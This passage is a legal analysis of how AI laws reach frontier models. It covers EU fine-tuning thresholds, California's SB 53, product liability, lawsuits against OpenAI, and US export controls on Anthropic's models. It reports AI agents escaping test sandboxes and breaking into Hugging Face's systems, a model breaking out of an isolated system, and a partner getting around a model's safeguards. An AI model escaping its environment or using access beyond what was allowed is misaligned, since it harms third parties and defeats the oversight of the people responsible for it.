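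Enforcement may also not begin in January. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and the court's order also covers the act's replacement. According to Jones Walker, the attorney general will not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules implementing the act to make that request, and the attorney general had not adopted them by 26 October.

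### The EU's one-third rule

Under the EU AI Act, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. Training the model took 6 × 200 billion × 100 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations, so the Act presumes systemic risk and the open-source exemption probably doesn't apply.

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to give companies building on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to comply with their own duties. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model can do, its acceptable uses, its architecture, and the type and origin of its training data. The annex does not require the developer to report how the model scores male and female applicants, and a developer that never had hiring in mind may not have tested this.

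The fine-tuner may not be entitled to the original developer's documentation, because Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act refers to providers of AI *systems* and the fine-tuner produces only a model. In practice, if the developer publishes its documentation, the fine-tuner can read it like anyone else.

Whether the fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model depends on how much it changes the old one. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission reserves this for modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it asks whether the modification used more than one third of the compute that went into the original training. In this case:

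- Original training: 1.2 × 10^26 operations
- One third of that: 4 × 10^25
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 200 billion × 2 billion, or 2.4 × 10^21

The fine-tuner would need about 17,000 times more compute, or some 33 trillion training tokens, to reach the threshold. Lowering the fraction to 15%, the figure Pistillo and Villalobos recommend for counting fine-tuning, would make no difference here.

If a modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 if it does not. For this model, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24, one twelfth of the threshold based on its actual compute. A developer that keeps its compute secret could therefore expose its customers to a stricter test.

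Because the threshold is relative to the original model's training compute, the same amount of modification can have different legal results. Training a small model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold for modifying it is a third of that, 2.4 × 10^23. A company that uses 3 × 10^23 operations to modify it becomes a provider. A company that uses the same amount to modify the large model does not become a provider, because this is only 0.25% of the original compute, although the large model is probably the more dangerous of the two.

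The Commission had a good reason to set a high threshold. Thousands of companies and hobbyists fine-tune models, mostly for harmless purposes, and few could write a provider's documentation for a model they did not train. Under a recital of the Act, even a modifier above the threshold has to document only its own changes.

But compute is a poor measure of what a modification does. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model's abilities depend on its data as well as its size. In their comparison, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in images, while a more general model with 3 billion scored 73.4. Similarly, fine-tuning on a small set of well-chosen or badly chosen examples can greatly change a model's results on one task. The fine-tuner in this case used 0.002% of the original compute and produced a model that discriminates against women. Someone who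 trains away a model's safeguards can also stay far below one third of the original compute.

The Act makes the toolmaker, as the provider of a high-risk system, mainly responsible for the hiring bias. From 2 December 2027, the toolmaker will have to manage the program's risks, examine relevant data for bias, and make human oversight possible. The developer's documentation will be of limited use because it describes the model before the fine-tuner changed it. Article 25(4) partly helps with this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The fine-tuner would have to sign such an agreement, and its hiring records are an obvious thing to include.

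Article 25 can also turn another company into the provider of a high-risk system. This happens if the company:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

If the employer stopped using the hiring program and asked an ordinary chatbot to rank its applicants, it would probably fall under the third rule and take on a provider's duties for a product it did not build. The chatbot's original provider would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate, including by supplying information and reasonable technical access. It would not have to cooperate if it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could easily do in its terms of use.

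### SB 53 ends with the first company

California's SB 53 applies to one of the four companies, the developer. It used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, so it is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report on the model.

The fine-tuner works on a frontier model but is not a frontier developer under SB 53, because a company qualifies only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. The toolmaker and the employer don't qualify either, since they train nothing. If the developer warns in its report against using the model for hiring, SB 53 does not require any of the other three to read the report.

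This result is reasonable for hiring bias, because the act concerns catastrophic risk and California has other laws against discrimination at work. It is harder to justify if the fine-tuner trains the model on hacking and removes its refusals, because the most dangerous version of the model would then belong to a company with no duties under the act.

### Duties in the wrong place

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that companies linked by flows of data increasingly produce an algorithm's results together, and that laws should take account of the whole chain. They describe an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company can no longer see who else is involved. In this case, the employer can identify the toolmaker and perhaps the fine-tuner, but the developer can identify none of the companies further down the chain because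 it published its weights.

As a result, a law can put duties on a company that cannot inspect the model. Colorado's 2024 act would have put such duties on the employer, and Article 25 may put them on an employer with a chatbot. Access to the weights would not help much, since the company could not tell from 200 billion numbers which records led the model to favor men. It would need the training records, which only the fine-tuner has.

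The toolmaker can test a hiring program for bias without knowing how the model inside it works. It could take 1,000 CVs, change only the applicant's sex in a copy of each, and compare the scores. If the women's copies score lower on average, the program is biased, whatever the cause. The toolmaker could then hide names from the model, but a career break or a women's college could still reveal an applicant's sex. A reliable fix would need better data from the fine-tuner or a different model. So it makes sense to require the toolmaker to test the program, but not to explain or correct the model.

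The opposite failure is a duty that stops before the harmful use. SB 53 limits its duties this way openly, and Colorado's new act does so by exempting component makers that lack actual knowledge. That exemption gives a company a reason not to ask what its customers are building.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses how governments should handle the risks from companies that build on another company's model. These downstream developers can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, which can defeat rules that bind only the original developer. But they are numerous, varied and hard to supervise, and direct rules could stifle useful work. Instead of regulating them directly, governments could make original developers reduce the risks of modification, for example by restricting what customers can change, or rely on softer tools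 such as voluntary guidance or clearer liability law. Williams and colleagues expect rules for original developers to be necessary, and think rules for downstream developers may also be justified if those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

The paper is mainly about severe misuse, and its preferred solution works less well for the hiring tool. The original developer could not have prevented the bias, which came from records it never had. With published weights, it also could not have restricted the fine-tuning. A narrow duty on the fine-tuner to describe its data and test the model for the purpose it advertises would take little work and would give the toolmaker the information it lacks.

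### Can contracts do the job?

Opponents of such duties can reply that companies already use contracts to pass information and responsibility from one company to the next. The toolmaker could refuse to buy the altered model without a description of the hiring records, test results for men and women, notice of every update and a promise to pay if any of this proved false. The employer could demand the same from the toolmaker. The parties know their product better than a legislature does, and they can change a contract in a week. Colorado's new act relies partly on such contracts, and Jones Walker advises employers to rewrite their supplier contracts to get the documentation and data they need.

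This works best between companies of similar size that deal with each other directly. A small toolmaker will usually have to accept a very large model company's standard terms. When a model's weights are published, there may be no negotiation, only a licence that comes with the download and normally includes no promises about quality. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. The employer has a contract with the toolmaker but not with the fine-tuner, and the rejected applicants have no contract with any of the companies that built the program.

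Colorado also limits how far contracts can shift liability. The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 act voids any clause that protects a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination through automated decisions. A contract can still protect a developer from liability for uses it never intended, if it has met its documentation duties, and any company can buy insurance. The ban covers contracts for the use of the technology in such decisions, and other contracts between a developer and a deployer. The fine-tuner and the toolmaker are both developers, so the ban might not cover a clause that makes the toolmaker pay for the fine-tuner's mistakes.

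In the EU, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement, and the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms. A small toolmaker can therefore point to the law when a supplier refuses. But companies can only pass on information they have. If the fine-tuner never compared its model's results for men and women, it has no figures to give the toolmaker.

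## Who is liable when a frontier model causes harm?

Anyone whose carelessness or defective product caused the harm can be liable. That may be the model's developer, the company that built a product on it, the user, or several of them. Courts decide this mostly under general laws that are older than today's AI. Frontier laws such as California's SB 53 add fines for developers, but they do not compensate the people harmed. The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to include software. California is suing OpenAI under general statutes on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

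### Fines and compensation

A company can face a regulatory penalty for breaking a rule, even if nobody was harmed. A company that has broken no regulation may still have to compensate a particular person for a loss.

Suppose a small firm sells an app, built on a frontier model, that tells people how to take their medicine. The app tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, and she ends up in hospital. To win a negligence claim, she would have to show that the firm or the model's developer failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by never testing answers to questions about doses. In a strict product liability claim, she would have to show that the product was defective, and the maker could not defend itself by proving that it had been careful.

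Either way, she must prove causation, meaning that she followed the app's advice and would not have taken the overdose without it. Courts also limit liability for remote or unforeseeable results. A developer might rely on that limit if a criminal used its model to plan an attack.

None of this depends on whether the app is an "AI system" or how much compute the developer used. An anonymous plaintiff's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), about OpenAI's GPT-4o, lists six claims, all from general law, including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition. She mainly alleges that OpenAI designed the model to agree with whatever delusion a user presented. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a similar view of existing law in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025): "All antitrust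 laws apply, all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply".

Wording still matters in some places, including in American product liability law, which developed around physical goods. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas its chatbots expressed.

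Laws that require intent are also difficult to apply when a model causes the harm. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says that if a foreign state had deliberately broken into Hugging Face this way, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That federal law covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission. A model is not a legal person, so a court would have to find that someone at OpenAI intended the break-in, but OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

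### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in October, so the old rules apply to that release. If another company launched a medicine app built on Large 4 in January 2027, the new rules would cover the app, but Mistral could argue that they don't cover the model because it reached the market before the deadline.

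Under recital 13 of the European Union's new directive, software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as an online service. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release.

The patient could claim for her injury. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data she does not use for work. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on another law. Discrimination alone does not count as damage, so the directive would not help women whom a biased hiring tool ranked too low.

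The patient's main problem would be evidence, because the developer and the app's maker hold the test results and logs. The directive helps her in several ways:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the defendant does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
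- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The presumptions are still useful in a case about a frontier model, because nobody can tell from the model's weights why it gave a wrong answer. The patient would not have to explain how the model arrived at the dose.

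### Is a model supplier a manufacturer?

As DataGuidance's *EU* notes, recital 13 treats software developers as manufacturers, including providers of AI systems as the AI Act defines them. The recital does not name providers of general-purpose models, but the directive covers software in general, and a model that somebody is running is software on any ordinary reading. A model developer could argue that the EU left model providers out on purpose, since the AI Act says that models are not systems on their own. This argument is weak, because the recital mentions system providers as an example of software developers.

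The developer's position depends more on how its model reaches the injured person:

| How the model reaches the person | Developer's probable position |
|---|---|
| In the developer's own chatbot | Manufacturer |
| Through an API, inside another company's app | Component maker |
| As weights that another company builds into its app, after a commercial release | Component maker |
| As free and open-source software from a non-commercial project | Neither; the app's maker is liable |

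A component can be intangible. Its maker is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if a defect in the component made the product defective. The patient could demand the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost. The model's developer would not be liable if the defect came from the app's design, for example because the app's own code had moved a decimal point.

According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the European Commission's 2022 draft counted a digital service as a component of a product if the product could not perform one of its functions without the service and the product's manufacturer controlled the connection. The draft's example is live traffic data in a navigation system. If an app sends every question through an API to a model on another company's servers, the model fits this description at least as well.

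The same recital says that information is not a product, which gives the developer its best argument for being neither a manufacturer nor a component maker. The developer could argue that a file of weights is information because it is a long list of numbers. That argument would probably fail once somebody ran the file, because the numbers then determine what the software does.

The argument is stronger for the model's answers. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An injured reader lost because inaccurate advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. The maker of the medicine app would surely cite that case. The patient could reply that the newspaper only carried a columnist's advice, while the app generated its own, and that the EU has since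 listed AI systems among products. No court has decided this question under the new directive.

The directive excludes open-source software unless the developer supplied it in the course of a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for free is outside the directive, but it covers a company that charges for its model or takes users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. If a firm builds the university's model into a product it sells, the firm, not the university, is liable for defects in the model.

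Unlike the AI Act's exemption, this exclusion has no exception for systemic risk, so in theory it would cover a non-commercial frontier model however dangerous it was. Few non-commercial projects can afford to train one, though. Mistral sells access to Large 4 and charges for some licences, so the exclusion probably would not protect the company.

A company can also become a model's manufacturer by substantially modifying it outside the original maker's control and then supplying it to others. The directive sets no compute threshold for this. Unless product safety law sets another test, a court looks at whether the change altered the product's original purpose or performance and increased its risks in ways the first maker had not foreseen. Someone who trained away a model's safeguards with little compute could therefore be liable as a manufacturer while staying far below the Commission's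 one-third threshold for new model providers.

In September 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let claimants ask courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's breach of a duty caused the system's harmful output. The proposal used the AI Act's definitions, so parties in ordinary negligence cases would have argued over what counts as a high-risk "AI system".

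In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies and victims of discrimination, whom the product rules do not help, must therefore rely on other EU rules or on national law.

### Can a company blame the AI?

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The law does not by itself make anyone liable. A plaintiff would still have to prove their case, and defendants could still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or point to someone else's fault.

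The act defines AI in nearly the same OECD-based sentence that SB 53 uses to define an AI model. The definition's wording matters little here, because the rule covers every company in the chain and becomes relevant only when a running model has allegedly hurt someone.

Under SB 53, by contrast, a large frontier developer that violates the act can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can recover in court. An injured member of the public has no claim under the act. But under the act, its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies, so the patient's negligence claim would be unchanged.

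Plaintiffs may also be able to use SB 53 indirectly, through California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can often base the "unlawful" part on a violation of another statute. The state's supreme court allowed this in 2013 for a federal banking law that gave customers no right to sue. However, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and can win an injunction or the return of money but not damages.

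In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes frontier systems as those "at the leading edge of AI capability", without a compute threshold. The nonprofits argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems.

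In a document filed for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. If that is right, compensation is a poor remedy for the worst cases, because no defendant could pay it. This is one of the better reasons for frontier laws to impose duties that apply before anyone is hurt.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The federal bill would establish that AI systems are products under US law and let injured people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn or breach of warranty. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it.

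The bill defines an AI system broadly and has no compute threshold, so it would cover a photo-sorting program as well as a chatbot on a frontier model. Broad wording burdens developers much less here than in a law that requires safety tests. The maker of a photo sorter would not have to run tests or report anything, and would owe nothing unless its program injured someone.

### California's suit against OpenAI

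On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, although an unfair competition claim could still be based on a violation of that law.

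Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while deliberately removing safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If a court agrees, OpenAI will also find it harder to argue in private cases that it could not have foreseen the harm, as AB 316 still allows defendants to do.

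OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. On the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that the harm unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the tests' benefit to society.

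Bonta wants court orders making OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says the request includes "monetary damages", which is misleading if it suggests compensation for Hugging Face.

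The penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Counting misleading statements could produce a far larger total. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, in a case where each misleading marketing communication about surgical mesh counted as a violation.

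OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolation and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). After Bonta sued, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. He said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

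Other states are relying on general law too. In August, 15 attorneys general led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack. They wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Florida Attorney General wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable as well.

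### What general law can reach

Bonta does not have to prove that the attack caused injuries or $1 billion in damage, the conditions that probably kept it outside SB 53's reporting duty. He also does not have to prove that OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train the experimental models, or that it had released them. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's own safety framework, while the Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements about ordinary security. SB 53 provides for penalties, but Bonta is asking a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models.

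The judge would have to decide what that change should be. Neither statute specifies how well a developer must isolate a test or how many people must watch it. An order to use "adequate" safeguards would leave OpenAI and the state arguing about what "adequate" means, while a detailed order could go out of date within months. Either order would bind only OpenAI, and the parties could settle before the court explained what the law requires of other developers.

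It is also unclear whether unsafe software testing is a public nuisance. California courts have accepted ambitious nuisance claims before. Three companies that had sold lead paint decades earlier agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after losing such a case. In 2021, though, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that the state's nuisance law did not extend to making and selling a lawful product. OpenAI can argue that testing is lawful and useful too. Bonta can reply that his complaint is about agents breaking into other people's computers, which is closer to a traditional nuisance than selling a product is.

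Even a complete victory for the state would not decide whether OpenAI owes Hugging Face anything. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim, prove its losses and show that OpenAI's carelessness caused them. By mid-November no court had ruled on any part of the state's case.

### Is compliance with a frontier law evidence of care?

In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence. For the presumption to apply, the violation must have caused the injury, the law must aim to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim must be someone the law was meant to protect. Violations of many SB 53 duties would not meet the first condition. For example, if a developer published its transparency report a month late, the delay would rarely cause an injury.

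A developer's duty to follow its own safety framework is more useful to a claimant. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to cut test environments off from the internet but leaves one connected, and a model escapes and disables a hospital's computers. Injured patients could argue that the broken promise violated SB 53 and caused their injuries. The developer might answer that SB 53 is about catastrophes and this incident was too small to be one. Even without the presumption, a jury could treat the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

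In the EU, courts presume that a product was defective if it breached mandatory product safety rules. It is uncertain whether the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk count as such rules. Injured people would argue that testing and risk reduction are plainly about safety. Providers could answer that those duties concern risks to society at large and do not set safety requirements for a particular product. Departing from the voluntary Code of Practice would not by itself be a breach.

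Compliance is usually evidence of care, but it does not settle whether a developer was careful enough. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that safety also depends on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Courts treat industry custom similarly. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, a tugboat owner lost barges in a storm that a radio would have warned it about. The court held the owner liable even though most tugs did not carry reliable radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

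That case would be a problem for OpenAI if it relied on Pusateri's point about other laboratories in a negligence suit. The point could even help the other side, because it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when every major laboratory has noticed it. Much would depend on when the laboratories noticed it. In April, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and it did. An injured party's lawyers could argue that this gave OpenAI a warning three months before the Hugging Face attack.

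If courts use frameworks as evidence and hold companies to the promises in them, cautious lawyers will advise companies to promise less. Publication limits this somewhat, because a claimant can compare one company's vague framework with a competitor's detailed one. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should produce better evidence, since the company does not write the auditor's conclusions. Incident reports will be harder to obtain. SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests, so an injured person might have to sue before asking for one.

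The legislature accepted that models behind the frontier may become dangerous too, and it left existing remedies alone. A developer whose model stayed below 10^26 operations might argue that the legislature had decided such models did not need safety frameworks, but an injured person could still show the jury what larger developers do and ask why this one did not do the same. The developer would probably reply that those precautions cost too much, and cost is a proper consideration in negligence. Even a small company that may not be able to afford months of outside testing can usually afford to disconnect a test machine from the internet.

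## How do dual-use and export rules reach AI models?

Export rules can stop a frontier model without defining "AI system" or "frontier model", because they apply to anything valuable that leaves the country or reaches foreigners. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models worldwide, although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The power was quick and broad, but it had few safeguards and lawyers disputed its legal basis. It also controlled who could use the models, not whether Anthropic had built and tested them safely.

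### Two meanings of "dual-use"

In export law, a dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. A machine tool that shapes parts for airliners can also shape parts for missiles, so licensing officials ask who is buying it and where it will go. In AI policy, the term usually means that the same ability can help or harm people, whether or not the use is military. President Biden's 2023 executive order mostly used "dual-use foundation model" in this sense. Hacking ability fits both meanings, but a model that writes convincing scam emails is dual-use only in the AI policy sense.

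Rules based on intended purpose miss uses that no provider intends. Hacking is an especially hard case because the honest and criminal uses can look the same. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique that worried the government in June was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A hospital's engineer might do this to protect the hospital's computers, while a criminal might do it to find a way in. A provider can truthfully describe its product as a tool for repairing code without that description revealing the danger.

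In January 2025 the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the American standards agency, issued a second draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). Under this guidance, a developer starts by working out who might misuse a planned model and how, and plans how to manage that risk. The developer then measures the model's abilities, protects the weights from theft, releases the model only with adequate safeguards, and watches for misuse after release.

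### What the security exclusions leave out

The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both exclude much of military AI. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems that a company or government supplies or uses "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" means that a product that also has civilian uses stays within the Act. Suppose Mistral sold Large 4 to a defence ministry, which built a targeting system on it. The Act would not cover the targeting system, but Mistral would keep its duties for the model because it also sells the model to civilians.

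The Act's exclusion for military uses refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. A court would probably still find that a company that trained a model solely for an army has no provider's duties under the Act, since the same article leaves national security to the member states.

The convention does not apply to national defence. It also lets each state exempt activities that protect its national security, as long as those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. An intelligence agency could therefore use a frontier model for surveillance without following the convention's rules on transparency and oversight, though other human rights treaties would still bind the state.

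Possible military use is the usual reason for controlling an item's export, whereas the AI Act excludes systems with an exclusively military purpose.

### Items, software and technology

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They apply to "items", meaning physical goods, software and technology. Technology is information, such as a blueprint, needed to develop, produce or use something. BIS lists controlled items under Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), which help determine where a company can send an item without a licence.

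An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in California gives controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, US export rules treat this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The rules don't cover most published software and technology.

AI models do not fit these categories neatly. The definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces that word back to at least 1996, long before chatbots were a concern.

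The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was mainly about advanced chips, but it also added a category for AI, ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in close allies. The control did not cover published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they had passed 10^26, since restricting them would achieve little when foreigners could download a better model.

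Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown describes this as a policy of non-enforcement, though the effect on developers was the same as a rescission. When Anthropic released Fable 5 a year later, officials were not enforcing any export classification for model weights.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

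Mythos 5 had strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5 was a public version that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic, in a letter it received on the evening of 12 June, that it now needed a licence for the "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed.

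Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, and they often come before wider public rules. This one cited two legal grounds:

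- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither ground depends on a definition of AI. Lutnick named the two models, so nobody had to decide whether they were frontier models or how much compute Anthropic had used to train them.

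The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's account that the technique had found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Outsiders cannot judge that reason without the evaluation.

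On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* lists new filters for harmful hacking requests, government access to future models before release, and the sharing of information about jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards).

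### Is using a model an export?

The 2025 rule covered model weights, but Lutnick's letter treated access to a running model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, however, BIS had said that using ordinary cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The vote suggests that House members thought BIS did not yet have that power.

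Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that it would be a considerable stretch to call access to Fable a "release" of technology, because users receive answers to their questions but never see the weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign laboratory might ask enough questions to distil its own model from the answers. But the rules do not count releasing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though people can slowly and imperfectly work out the source code from it.

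That comparison helps Anthropic less with users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. In their case, the company's better argument is that the model never left its servers.

Rozenshtein suggests that some model answers might be controlled technology, such as those containing information necessary for using hacking tools that the EAR already covers. This theory fits the danger more closely because it would cover a working attack but not a poem. However, Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers could help anyone develop or use.

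The licence requirement was also much wider than its second legal ground, section 744.22, which is about military intelligence in particular countries. Anthropic needed a licence even to serve a Canadian lawyer. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and wanted a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so there was probably little left for the judge to cancel.

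### Few limits on a broad power

The power had some limits. Anthropic could apply for licences, customers could sue, and members of Congress could ask questions. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual federal rules on public consultation and judicial review, so a plaintiff has to make a harder argument, such as that the department acted outside its powers.

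Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. However, the Act has a process for identifying emerging technologies that includes review across departments and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. They also asked what standard he had applied, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and whether open-weight models still in public use had the same ability.

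The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office notes that the negotiations that ended the suspension took place out of public view. Lutnick partly relaxed the controls but reserved the right to change their scope again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

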